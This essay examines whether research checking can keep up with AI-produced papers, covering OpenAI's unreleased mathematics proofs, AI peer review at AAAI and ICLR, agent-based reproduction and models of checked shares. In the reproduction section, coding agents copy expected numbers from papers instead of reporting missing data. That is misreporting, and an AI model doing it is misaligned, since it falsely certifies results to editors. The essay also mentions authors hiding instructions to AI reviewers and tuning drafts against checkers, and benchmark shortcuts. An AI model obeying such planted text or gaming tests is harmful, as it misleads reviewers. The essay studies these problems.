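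Holding results back until experts approve them also has problems. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It did not release the 1,147-page proof because a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced first that it is correct. Everyone else has to wait until the committee has read it. Mathematicians told Hindustan Times that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely.

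Townsend suggested a compromise: announcing the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. OpenAI could have also published a full list of the theorems it believed its model had proved, and added the remaining proofs as it verified them. The student would then have known that her problem was on the list, and readers would have had about 156 families to deal with at first instead of 372. Useful ideas in the unverified manuscripts would have stayed hidden for longer, but that seems acceptable when the company can put more computing into formalisation and readers can't easily find more time. A public record of corrections is useful either way, but someone who downloaded a manuscript on the first day and never looks at the repository again won't see it.

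Waiting may also save effort. The October release included a claimed solution of the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture concerns how small a region can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published a proof that it said covers any number of dimensions. If the later proof is right, a referee who had started on the first one would have spent much of that time on a special case.

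### What happened next

Dan Roberts, a research leader at OpenAI, said the company would keep adding formal proofs and corrections. On 29 November Infobae reported three withdrawals and formal proofs for about 42% of the main results, the same figures as in mid-October. Either the repository had changed little since then or the newspaper was repeating old numbers.

Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October and discussed, among other things, how to organise the checking. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts guiding the construction of shared libraries. It also asks universities to recognise this kind of work, since a mathematician currently gets more credit for a new theorem than for spending a month verifying a machine's theorem. The report acknowledges that many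 of its proposed changes may add to the burden on faculty for a while.

Some researchers have started to use the results without waiting for the proofs to be checked. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the 372 families for lemmas and techniques that could be useful elsewhere. Xie corrected some statements and assumptions but did not certify the proofs or establish who first had the ideas. Xie then used a lemma from one family to study how large certain circuits must be to carry out a computation. A contradiction could have exposed a mistake in the lemma, but a false lemma can also lead to a plausible new theorem, which would then need correcting too.

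## Using AI to check papers

Mathematicians would probably need several hours to referee OpenAI's manuscripts for each hour of computing used to produce them. If AI could also do the checking, that work would take computing time instead of mathematicians' time.

The shortage of referees would no longer matter if AI models have made papers as cheap to check as they have made them to write. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports that reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study from a leading economics journal. By contrast, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI's 2026 conference in less than a day, for under $1 each. At that price, reviewing every manuscript Elsevier received in 2025 would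 cost about $4.2 million. A journal that received twice as many papers would buy twice as much computing, and its editors would not have to wait for referees to accept invitations.

But a dollar paid for a set of comments, while $365 paid for rerunning the analysis. Evidence that AI writes useful comments doesn't show that it can find a specific error in a paper or reproduce a result from data and code.

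### Comments on manuscripts

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the AAAI system around OpenAI's GPT-5 and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The model assessed each paper's overall argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in five stages. It could search the web for related work and run Python code to test a calculation. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The review carried a clear AI label, gave no score and did not replace a human review.

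The team asked authors and committee members to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine questions, with the largest gap (0.67 points) for accurately identifying technical errors. But respondents also rated AI reviews as more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points). About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

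These are the opinions of people who chose to answer and who knew which reviews came from AI. Authors returned only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. They also liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, and an author isn't the best judge of whether a criticism of her own paper is right. Among committee members, who had less at stake, about 47% said the AI had raised a concern that a human reviewer would have struggled to find, and 49% said it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

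The citations in the reviews, at least, were reliable. Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews through an automated tool and looked up the doubtful ones by hand. The only mistake they found was a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

A year earlier, ICLR had used AI to improve the reviews that people wrote. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomised experiment on 44,831 reviews. They divided papers into three groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would receive feedback from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The feedback pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It cost about 50 cents a review, and reviewers could ignore it.

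Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received AI feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Being selected for feedback lengthened a review by an average of 14 words. Two researchers who didn't know which version came first preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, but Thakkar and colleagues had drawn these cases from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions. Papers in the feedback and control groups had similar acceptance rates. The system was designed not to suggest new criticisms, so the experiment shows that AI can get reviewers to write more clearly, but not that they caught more errors.

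### Finding errors

A stricter test is to give the system a paper with a known flaw. Biswas and colleagues took 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 conference and had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, create 783 altered versions, each with one planted flaw. A language model then judged whether each review had identified the planted flaw. The table compares the full AAAI system with a single request to review the paper.

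| Type of flaw | Altered papers | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall argument | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments and evaluation | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system caught many more flaws, though it still missed more than a third. The final review caught fewer flaws of significance than the stage devoted to them, which had caught 53%. The model left out some of the flaws it had found when it compiled the review.

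Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. When a model changes only one passage, the change may contradict something elsewhere in the paper. The mislabelled mice in the earlier example caused no such contradiction, because the whole paper relies on the wrong numbers.

The AAAI study's test also doesn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would find every planted flaw. Suppose 100 papers in 1,000 contain a serious error, and a checker catches 64 of them but also flags 20% of the 900 sound papers. Only 26% of its 244 warnings are right. If a specialist needs two hours to assess each warning, the warnings take 488 hours, or about half an hour for every paper submitted, however little the computing costs. When submissions double, so do those hours. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, there would be 82 warnings, and 78% of them would be right. Whether checking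 a paper can take as little effort as writing one therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

### Reproducing results

Brodeur and colleagues tested reproduction and error detection on published papers, some with real mistakes that the organisers already knew about. At seven events between February and November 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a paper from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology, along with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks (further analyses to test whether the conclusion holds up).

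Human-only teams couldn't use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and promised not to read the paper, data or code themselves. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A major error is one that could affect the claim being tested.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
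| Average minutes to reproduce them, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that had ChatGPT's help, but the evidence for this gap is weaker than its size suggests. The difference in averages is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), though the result is clearer after adjusting for the event and the team's skills. Much of the advantage came from teams without AI that used Stata, a statistics program. ChatGPT's help also didn't make reproduction measurably faster or more successful.

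The average team missed about 85% of the errors the organisers knew about. The adjusted differences between groups imply that human-only teams found roughly 22% of them, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. Teams also reported an average of 0.68 errors that weren't real, with no clear difference between the groups. The AI-led teams' main problem was therefore overlooking real errors rather than reporting false ones.

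A successful reproduction is weak evidence that the code is right. Before the events, the organisers reproduced all the selected results, including those from papers with known coding errors, with only small adjustments such as new file paths.

Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound on what AI could do alone even at the time, because ChatGPT's built-in tools ran Python while the teams worked with papers in Stata or R. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested later systems called coding agents, which run a program, read the error messages and try again without a person's help. The agents received the materials for 54 social science papers and 221 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and every task for 78.0% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%. The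 researchers had left out results that didn't come out the same in three runs by hand, so these rates apply to papers whose materials basically work.

Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised this every time. When the team also gave them the published paper, Claude's overall accuracy rose slightly, but its recognition of the impossible tasks fell to 63%, and Codex's fell to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. That is a serious fault in a checker, since it could certify results as reproduced even when data were missing. Ten tasks is a very small sample. A journal could avoid the problem by withholding the reported results from the agent.

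AI also helps people reproduce results faster than it did in 2024. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in which five data scientists tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They took 2.11 times as long alone as with an agent running GPT-5.4. The agent did everything except the initial set-up in 19 of its 25 sessions. The five participants also co-wrote the study, and nobody independently confirmed that the reproduced results were correct. The trial is good evidence that agents save time, but it did not measure whether people who rely on them notice fewer errors, as the AI-assisted teams did in 2024.

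Someone still has to decide which of an agent's results to trust. Nadgir and colleagues asked several OpenAI models how confident they were in their answers. The models' average stated confidence was 32%, although 93% of the answers were right. Stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so an editor couldn't use it to pick out the few reproductions that need a second look.

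### Writing for the checker

Authors will adapt to a checker once they know that journals use one. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and reviewing. It cites controlled studies in which changes to a manuscript shifted an AI reviewer's judgement without improving the evidence. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts. These tricks could work equally well when a human referee pastes the paper into a chatbot without telling the journal.

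Wang and colleagues point out that a higher score for the same content may simply reflect clearer writing, and doesn't show that a conference would change its decision. Human referees respond to presentation too, but an author can run an AI reviewer on far more drafts than a referee would agree to read, and keep the one it criticises least.

If a checker detects a certain flaw 64% of the time and each rewording is an independent trial, an author has a 36% chance of getting the flaw past it with one version and an 89% chance that at least one of five versions passes. In practice the attempts won't be independent, so the gain will be smaller. An author who tests versions this way may also fix some real mistakes, which is a good reason to let authors use such tools before they submit. But the editor then learns much less when the journal runs the same tool. Biswas and colleagues kept AAAI's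 exact prompts secret partly to make such tuning harder.

### Errors that author and checker share

An AI system that writes papers and one that checks them may have learned from much of the same text, or may even be the same model. If that text contains a common mistake, such as misusing a statistical test, the writing system may repeat it and the checking system may accept it as normal practice.

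Shared blind spots can greatly reduce what a journal's checker finds, because an AI system that writes a paper will usually check its own work first. Suppose the author system makes 100 errors, then finds and corrects 64. If the journal's checker also catches 64% of errors, and its misses are independent of the author system's, it will find about 23 of the remaining 36. If it has exactly the same blind spots, it will find none, because the author system has already removed every error the checker can detect. The checker would still score 64% on a test with planted errors. GPT-5.4 inserted flaws into the AAAI papers deliberately, so that test can't reveal mistakes that a model makes without detecting them.

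The direct evidence on shared blind spots is weak. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated itself. The study covers one old model in one field and doesn't show whether a different company's model would have done better.

Results from Nadgir and colleagues point the other way, at least for reproduction. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 with two different sets of supporting software, and it failed 7 of 39 tasks with each. The outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so only one task failed in both runs, which is about the overlap expected if the failures were unrelated. But many failures came from software that wouldn't install, time running out or the choice of the wrong number from the output. Changing the tools can affect all of these,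 so two copies of a model might still accept the same bad argument.

Journals can reduce the risk by using checks that don't depend on a model's opinion. Lean's proof checker, which verified some of OpenAI's mathematical results, has no training data in common with the author, and neither does a new laboratory experiment. Rerunning the code is also a fairly independent check, but only possible if the necessary materials have been released. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random-number seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a particular run had been released for only 38%.

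### What better models have changed

The usual reply to all these failures is that checkers improve with each generation of models. They have improved quickly at reproducing results. CORE-Bench, released in 2024, tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent at the time, which used GPT-4o, solved 19% of the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 later solved 51% with the same supporting software.

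Nadgir and colleagues corrected the test after finding 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. They then ran successive OpenAI models, at the same reasoning setting, on the new version's 39 tasks. GPT-5 solved 33, GPT-5.1 34, GPT-5.2 37, GPT-5.3-Codex 38 and GPT-5.4 37. With so few tasks, chance could explain much of the rise from 33 to 37, and little room is left for improvement. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each solved 17.

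An AI model with a near-perfect score on one test can do much worse on other archives of data and code. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 97% of the CORE-Bench tasks but only 62% of those that Alizadeh and colleagues set. CORE-Bench takes its papers from a site that stores each one in a standard, runnable package. Alizadeh and colleagues used social science archives with missing R packages and file paths that worked only on the author's computer, and Codex often failed to get past these problems. Claude Opus 4.6 handled all of them, so this obstacle may soon disappear.

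Agents have had more trouble with *REPRO-Bench* (2025), in which they judge whether a paper's main findings agree with its data and code. Alizadeh and colleagues put the best reported accuracy on that test at 36.6%. *PaperRepro* has since done better with a system that splits the work among several agents.

The trend in finding errors is much less clear. Brodeur and colleagues saw no sign that AI-led teams got better at it during 2024, relative to human-only teams, but a year is short and the models changed little. The AAAI study measured one system at one time. Newer models probably find more errors too, given the progress in reproduction, but that progress doesn't show how many more. Author systems are also improving, and the mistakes they stop making will probably be those that were easiest to catch.

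A direct comparison would mean giving current models the papers from the 2024 events and scoring them against the same list of known errors. But Brodeur and colleagues have since published descriptions of those errors, so a new model's training data may include the answers.

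## How the share of checked findings would change if output multiplied

AI models have become much better at rerunning analyses, and may soon find more errors than people can follow up. How much this helps depends on how fast output grows compared with the capacity to examine it. The table compares these growth rates at each stage of scrutiny. The rows cover different periods, so a larger percentage may only reflect a longer period.

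| Case | Stage of scrutiny | Growth of output | Growth of capacity | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals on ScholarOne | Editors and referees | Submissions up 33% in a year | Referees accepted at least as many invitations in 2024 as in 2018 | Success rate of invitations, and the share of papers that reach referees |
| *Organization Science* | Editors and referees | Submissions up 42% in two years | Number of editors roughly doubled | Attention to data in referee reports with AI writing |
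| AAAI conference | Reviewers | Submissions doubled in a year | Committee tripled | Probably reviewers' experience |
| ASE conference | Reviewers | Papers sent to review up 178% in five years | Committee up 120% | Time per paper, if members' hours stayed the same |
| arXiv | Moderators | Submissions up 96% in two years | Unknown (150 to 300 moderators in 2026) | Authors' freedom to post as many papers as they like |
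| American academics | Readers | Literature roughly tripled, 1977–2005 | Reading time per academic up 20% | Minutes per article, from 48 to 31 |
| OpenAI's mathematics | Specialist readers | 722 manuscripts in one day | None in the short run | Checking before publication |
| AI checkers | AI, then people | As fast as submissions | Computing grows with the budget, people's time does not | Follow-up of warnings |

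AAAI and *Organization Science* kept up by recruiting. But nobody can quickly recruit specialists in a narrow branch of mathematics or order researchers to read more, so papers that depend on them wait or get less of their time.

Hardly any of this attention amounts to a check of the finding.

### How many findings anyone checks now

About 1.4% of health research studies are attempts to reproduce an earlier one (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 4.1%), according to 40 estimates that Bobrovitz, Ware and colleagues pooled in *Prevalence of Reproducible Health Sciences Research*. The share of findings that get checked could be lower, because several teams may test the same famous result, or higher, because one project may test dozens of results.

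Economists have instead taken a set of papers and looked for later replications. *Replications in Development Economics* (Sukhtankar, 2017) covered 1,138 empirical papers published in ten leading general-interest journals between 2000 and 2015, and found that 71 of them, or 6.2%, had a replication in another published or working paper. The share for the whole field is probably lower, since these were leading journals. *Assessing the Rate of Replication in Economics* (Berry, Coffman and colleagues, 2017) looked at 70 empirical papers from a single year of the *American Economic Review*, one of the field's most prestigious journals. Later work had at least partly replicated 29% of them, or 60% if robustness tests and extensions are included. Even authors who worked on the same topics were unsure how many replications existed.

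Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer compared these two economics reviews with a third and concluded that the estimates differ mainly because each team defined replication differently. The 29% is therefore best read as the figure for prominent papers under a broad definition of replication, and the 1.4% as closer to the figure for ordinary papers.

### Output grows *k*-fold and checks *m*-fold

If people now check a share *s* of findings, output grows *k*-fold and the number of checks grows *m*-fold, the new share is

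*s* × *m*/*k*

up to a maximum of 100%. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) considers the case where reviewers' capacity stays fixed, so that effort per manuscript falls roughly as 1/*k*. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, use a more general version. In their model, the share of claims that a community verifies equals its capacity divided by the number of claims times the cost of settling one. They also adjust the cost for how decisive the evidence is. A 100-hour experiment that is only half decisive counts as 200 hours. So *m* can rise because people spend more time on checks, because each check takes less time or because it settles more.

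The values of *k* and *m* in this table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Share checked now | Output ×2, same checks | Output ×10, same checks | Output ×10, checks ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (0.4–4.1%), health studies | 0.7% (0.2–2.1%) | 0.14% (0.04–0.41%) | 0.42% (0.12–1.2%) |
| 6.2%, development economics | 3.1% | 0.62% | 1.9% |
| 29%, *American Economic Review* | 14.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% |

The proportional fall in the checked share depends only on *m*/*k*, so the uncertainty about *s* doesn't affect it. But where checks are already rare, a reader's chance of picking an unchecked paper at random hardly changes. At a baseline of 1.4%, a tenfold rise in output with no extra checks takes the unchecked share from 98.6% to 99.86%. The number of unchecked findings grows much more. In a field that went from 10,000 findings to 100,000, it would rise from 9,860 to 99,860.

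The number of checks could grow quickly if AI does them. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had language models reanalyse the data from 180 published studies. The models produced no usable estimate for 11 studies, and for the rest they reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original in 80% of cases but came close to the original effect size in only 24%. In a subset that people had also reanalysed, the models agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the people 83%. These agreement rates don't measure accuracy, because a reanalyst who always makes the same choices as the original authors will agree with them even when they are wrong.

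This kind of growth applies only to some checks. IFP, an American think tank, expects automated replication to be limited in the near term to computational studies with shared data, which are still a small part of the biomedical work worth replicating. In the development economics figures, 77.5% of the 71 replications reanalysed existing data. These reanalyses covered about 4.8% of all the papers, and all other kinds of check, including those with new data, covered another 1.4%. If, for example, output grew fivefold and reanalyses twentyfold while the number of other checks stayed the same, the share of papers with a reanalysis would rise from 4.8% to 19%, and the share with any other check would fall from 1.4% to 0.28%.

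A field in that position would look better checked than before, but a reanalysis can miss faults in the original data. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reproduced more than 85% of published claims from the original materials. When they varied the analysis, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. The drug study with mislabelled mice could pass both tests, because both rely on the original data.

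### The chance that a reader notices

Readers also catch errors without running a formal check. If *n* careful readers each spot an error with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table gives this for two values of *p*. The lower value is an illustration, and the higher is close to what experiments with referees have found.

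| Careful readers | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |

The best-known experiment is by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They sent 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method inserted. The average referee found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Two of the three groups of referees received training between papers, but it made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has since found that training may slightly improve error detection. *The Peer Review Process* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, who put eight errors into a paper and found that no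 referee caught more than five.

Referees differed a great deal in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, whereas chance alone would have produced about 1.4 if all referees had been equally skilled and all the errors equally hard to find. A paper with two referees may get two who each find five errors or none.

A *p* of 0.3 is probably too high for ordinary readers, because editors ask referees to look for faults, whereas people who read a published paper mostly want to use it. Referees could also find all the planted errors in the text. Schroter and colleagues found that referees most often caught flawed randomisation, a basic fault in a trial. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection caught it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

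Some errors are therefore much easier to find than others, and the formula overestimates the chance of finding an error when *p* is an average. If half of all errors have a *p* of 0.2 and the other half cannot be found by reading only the paper, the average is still 0.1, and two readers still have about an 18% chance of finding a randomly chosen error. But twenty readers have only a 49% chance instead of 88%, because the last fifteen or so mostly find errors that the first few already found.

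AI systems also tend to miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven systems. Each system caught between 30 and 71 of the errors. Seven errors escaped all eleven systems, whereas fewer than one in 1,000 would have if the systems' misses had been independent. All seven were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported every measure they took, so there was no suspicious sentence to spot.

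The formula also gives only the chance that someone notices an error, which may not help other readers. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) describes how researchers' tests of a paper end up scattered across private notes, code repositories and social media, so later readers have to start again. If, for example, only one in four readers who find an error report it publicly, the effective *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.025. The chance of a public report is then 40% with twenty readers and 5% with two.

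### When a few papers get most of the readers

These figures assume that every paper gets the same number of readers, but citations suggest that attention is concentrated on a small part of the literature, more so in large fields. As an illustration, the next table assumes that every paper contains one serious error, *p* is 0.1 and a field has time for 2,000 careful readings a year. In the concentrated version, 100 papers get 15 readers each, 500 get one each and the rest get none.

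| Papers published | Errors found, readings spread evenly | Errors found, readings concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 129 (12.9%) |
| 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 129 (2.6%) |

When readers concentrate on famous papers, they find about a third fewer errors than they would if they were spread evenly. The fifteenth reader of a famous paper has only a 2.3% chance of being the first to notice its error, while the first reader of an obscure paper has a 10% chance. If output grows fivefold and readers stay concentrated, they find about as many errors as before, and nearly all the new errors go unnoticed. If they are spread evenly, they find slightly more than before, because no paper gets a second reader who might find the same mistake as the first.

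This count gives an error in a paper that nobody uses the same weight as one in a paper that a hundred laboratories rely on. The comparison changes if the well-read papers are also the ones people rely on. Suppose, again for illustration, that in the field of 1,000 papers the 100 well-read ones account for 80% of later use, the next 500 for 15% and the unread ones for 5%. The chance that someone has noticed the error behind a given use is then 65% with concentrated reading and 19% with even reading.

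### Following up an AI checker's warnings

An AI checker can read the papers that have no human readers, but a person has to decide which of its warnings are right. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 papers contain serious errors, and the checker catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It gives 1,200 correct warnings and 800 false ones, and a person has to look at all 2,000. Of the 8,000 papers it passes, 800 still contain serious errors, which is one in ten, compared with one in five before the check.

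The share of bad papers in this example is fairly close to what checks have found. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports coding errors in about a quarter of the economics and political science studies it examined, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages. Many coding errors don't change a paper's conclusion, but papers can also have serious errors outside the code. The result depends heavily on the share of bad papers. If only 500 of the 10,000 papers had serious errors, the same checker would give 300 correct warnings and 950 false ones, so about three quarters of the follow-up would be wasted.

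The 60% also lies between the results of two tests with planted errors. The best system in one test caught 27% (*ProReviewer*, 2026), and the best in the other, which used astrophysics papers, caught about 71% (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). The 10% is more doubtful. The system that did best in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody established how many were right. A checker like that would flag every paper. To flag only one sound paper in ten, it would have to report only the problems it rated as serious, and it might then catch fewer real errors.

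If output grows fivefold and experts can still assess only 2,000 warnings a year, the checker gives 10,000 warnings on 50,000 papers and the experts assess a fifth of them. They confirm errors in 1,200 of the 10,000 bad papers, or 12%, down from 60%. If assessing a warning took as long as examining a paper, the same experts working without the checker would examine 2,000 papers at random and find at most 400 errors. The checker is still well worth having because it triples what they find at any level of output, but the share of errors they confirm falls in inverse proportion to *k*. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) states the general condition that filtering lasts only while the effort of verifying one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the community's capacity.

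### Checking only what matters

It may not matter if the share of checked findings falls. Most papers have little influence, and a false result that nobody uses wastes only the time that went into it. A $500 check on a paper with a 20% chance of a serious error is worthwhile only if finding the error would save more than $2,500. Few papers would meet that condition, but one that a drug company plans to base a trial on easily would. On this view, a field with ten times as many papers needs more checks only if it has more findings that people depend on.

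Something like this already happens. Sukhtankar found that a paper's citation count was the strongest predictor of whether anyone replicated it. A reader who commented on Dahl's post about the surge in submissions proposed making this a formal policy, with a light check for every article and full peer review only for those whose reliability is particularly important. There is also a case for tolerating errors. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025) cites an argument by Shiffrin and colleagues that science may need many results that fail to replicate, possibly close to the present level, to progress as fast as it can. It also cites the opposing view that discovery without replication can have negative value when others build on it.

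Unchecked findings would do even less harm if readers treated them as provisional. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* quotes Tyner and colleagues (2026) as writing that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". But the same article lists six studies in which people predicted replication rates and tended to guess too high. Readers who already trust papers too much are unlikely to lower their expectations just because the share of checked papers has fallen from 1.4% to 0.14%.

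Selective checking also requires someone to recognise the important findings before people depend on them. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a field has 10,000 findings, 100 of which will turn out to matter, and its researchers can check 150. With perfect foresight, they would check all 100 that matter. A screening method that flags 80% of the important findings and 5% of the others would give them 80 important candidates and 495 unimportant ones. If they chose 150 of these at random, they would check about 21 of the important findings.

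Output then grows fivefold, but all the new findings are unimportant, which is the most favourable case for the argument. The screening method still flags the same 80 important findings, but now along with nearly 2,500 others, so the 150 checks reach fewer than five of the important ones. This is still far better than choosing papers at random, which would reach 1.5 of the important findings before the growth and 0.3 after it. But the extra papers do harm even though nobody will ever use them, because they make the important ones harder to pick out. The argument holds only if screening improves as output grows.

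A field could wait to see which papers people use and check those, rather than predict which will matter. It would then find some errors only after other researchers had built on them, and would have to reach those researchers. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, followed replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments on its own papers between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments and kept citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found substantive problems. Citations don't show whether an author believes a result, and the replicators and original authors often disagreed about whether the original result still stood. But these were prominent papers, and the comments appeared in the same journal, so a late check on a less visible paper is unlikely to have more effect.

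A further objection, from You and colleagues, is that rarer checks give authors less reason to be right. In their model, a researcher divides her effort between making a claim true and making it look good. The benefit of making it look good is proportional to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance that the people who judge the work obtain real evidence about it. If that benefit is high enough, she puts no effort into truth. They regard this collapse as inevitable if the capacity to check claims stays fixed while the number of claims grows and imitation gets easier.

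In this model, the fall in checks matters much less in some fields than in others. For example, if *q* falls from 6% to 1.2% when output grows fivefold, the return on looks rises by only 5%, because there was already little chance of being caught. If *q* falls from 80% to 16%, the return more than quadruples. A fivefold rise in output would therefore harm incentives most in fields where experts used to verify nearly everything, as mathematicians have tried to do. In fields where replication was always rare, the greater threat is that AI makes it easier to look good, which raises the return on looks whatever happens to *q*.

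### Findings that people use in bulk

The argument for selective checking also assumes that people use findings one at a time, but medical meta-analyses combine the results of many studies into a single estimate, which doctors may then follow without looking at the studies behind it. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* states that poorly conducted clinical research gets published and feeds into systematic reviews, but does not measure how often.

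Studies that seem too minor to check individually can together distort a review's conclusion. For example, a review might give equal weight to 20 small studies of a treatment that does nothing. Sixteen are sound and their results average zero, while four contain errors and each report an effect of 0.5. The combined estimate is 0.1, which could be enough to recommend a cheap treatment. Errors in different directions would tend to cancel out, but authors and journals prefer positive results, so published errors are likely to lean the same way. At the 1.4% rate, there is a 75% chance that none of the 20 studies has been checked. With ten times the output and no extra checks, that chance rises to 97%.

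Part of the argument still holds, because the people doing a review can see that these 20 studies matter. They could ask for the data and reanalyse all 20 before combining them. That is much less work than checking every study in the field, and AI could do much of it where the data are shared.

Training an AI model on the scientific literature involves no comparable moment. Developers collect papers in bulk, so a paper that no one has read can still influence the model's answers to researchers. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) warn that future AI systems will inherit noise from a polluted scientific record and pass it on to both people and automated research. They describe their account of the risks as intentionally exaggerated, and they don't measure any of these effects.

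When output grows faster than checking, such training data contains fewer corrections per finding, even if the share of wrong papers stays the same. If a fifth of papers are wrong before and after output grows tenfold, a model still learns from four right papers for every wrong one. But in the field that went from 10,000 findings to 100,000 with 140 checks each time, the data would include one check for every 71 findings before the growth and one for every 714 after it. A developer could give replications more weight in training, or leave out papers that failed to replicate, but only for the few findings that somebody had checked.

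## Relying on later use to catch errors in AI-produced research

A wrong paper can enter an AI model's training data without anyone relying on it in particular. But most important findings have users who rely on them, and a wrong finding can make those users' work fail. If such failures expose errors reliably enough, then instead of inspecting every result that AI produces, researchers can publish everything, let others build on it, and correct the errors that turn up.

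Relying on later use has advantages over refereeing. Users care whether a result is right, and the results that matter most get the most tests because more people use them. This checking takes no extra expert time, since users would do their own work anyway. AI may also reveal errors sooner, if an agent can build on a result in an hour instead of a year.

Physics advanced because later work kept exposing mistakes, even when whole generations had judged badly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give up the idea.

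### When use exposes an error

Later use is a good substitute for inspection only if all of these hold:

- Someone uses the result.
- The error makes that use fail in a way the user can see.
- The user traces the failure to the result, and not to her own work.
- This happens before too much else depends on the result.
- The failure does no more harm than people can accept.

Modest doubts about each step compound. If each of the first four steps holds 80% of the time when the ones before it hold, users catch 41% of errors in time. At 95% each, they catch 81%. The table applies the list to four kinds of result.

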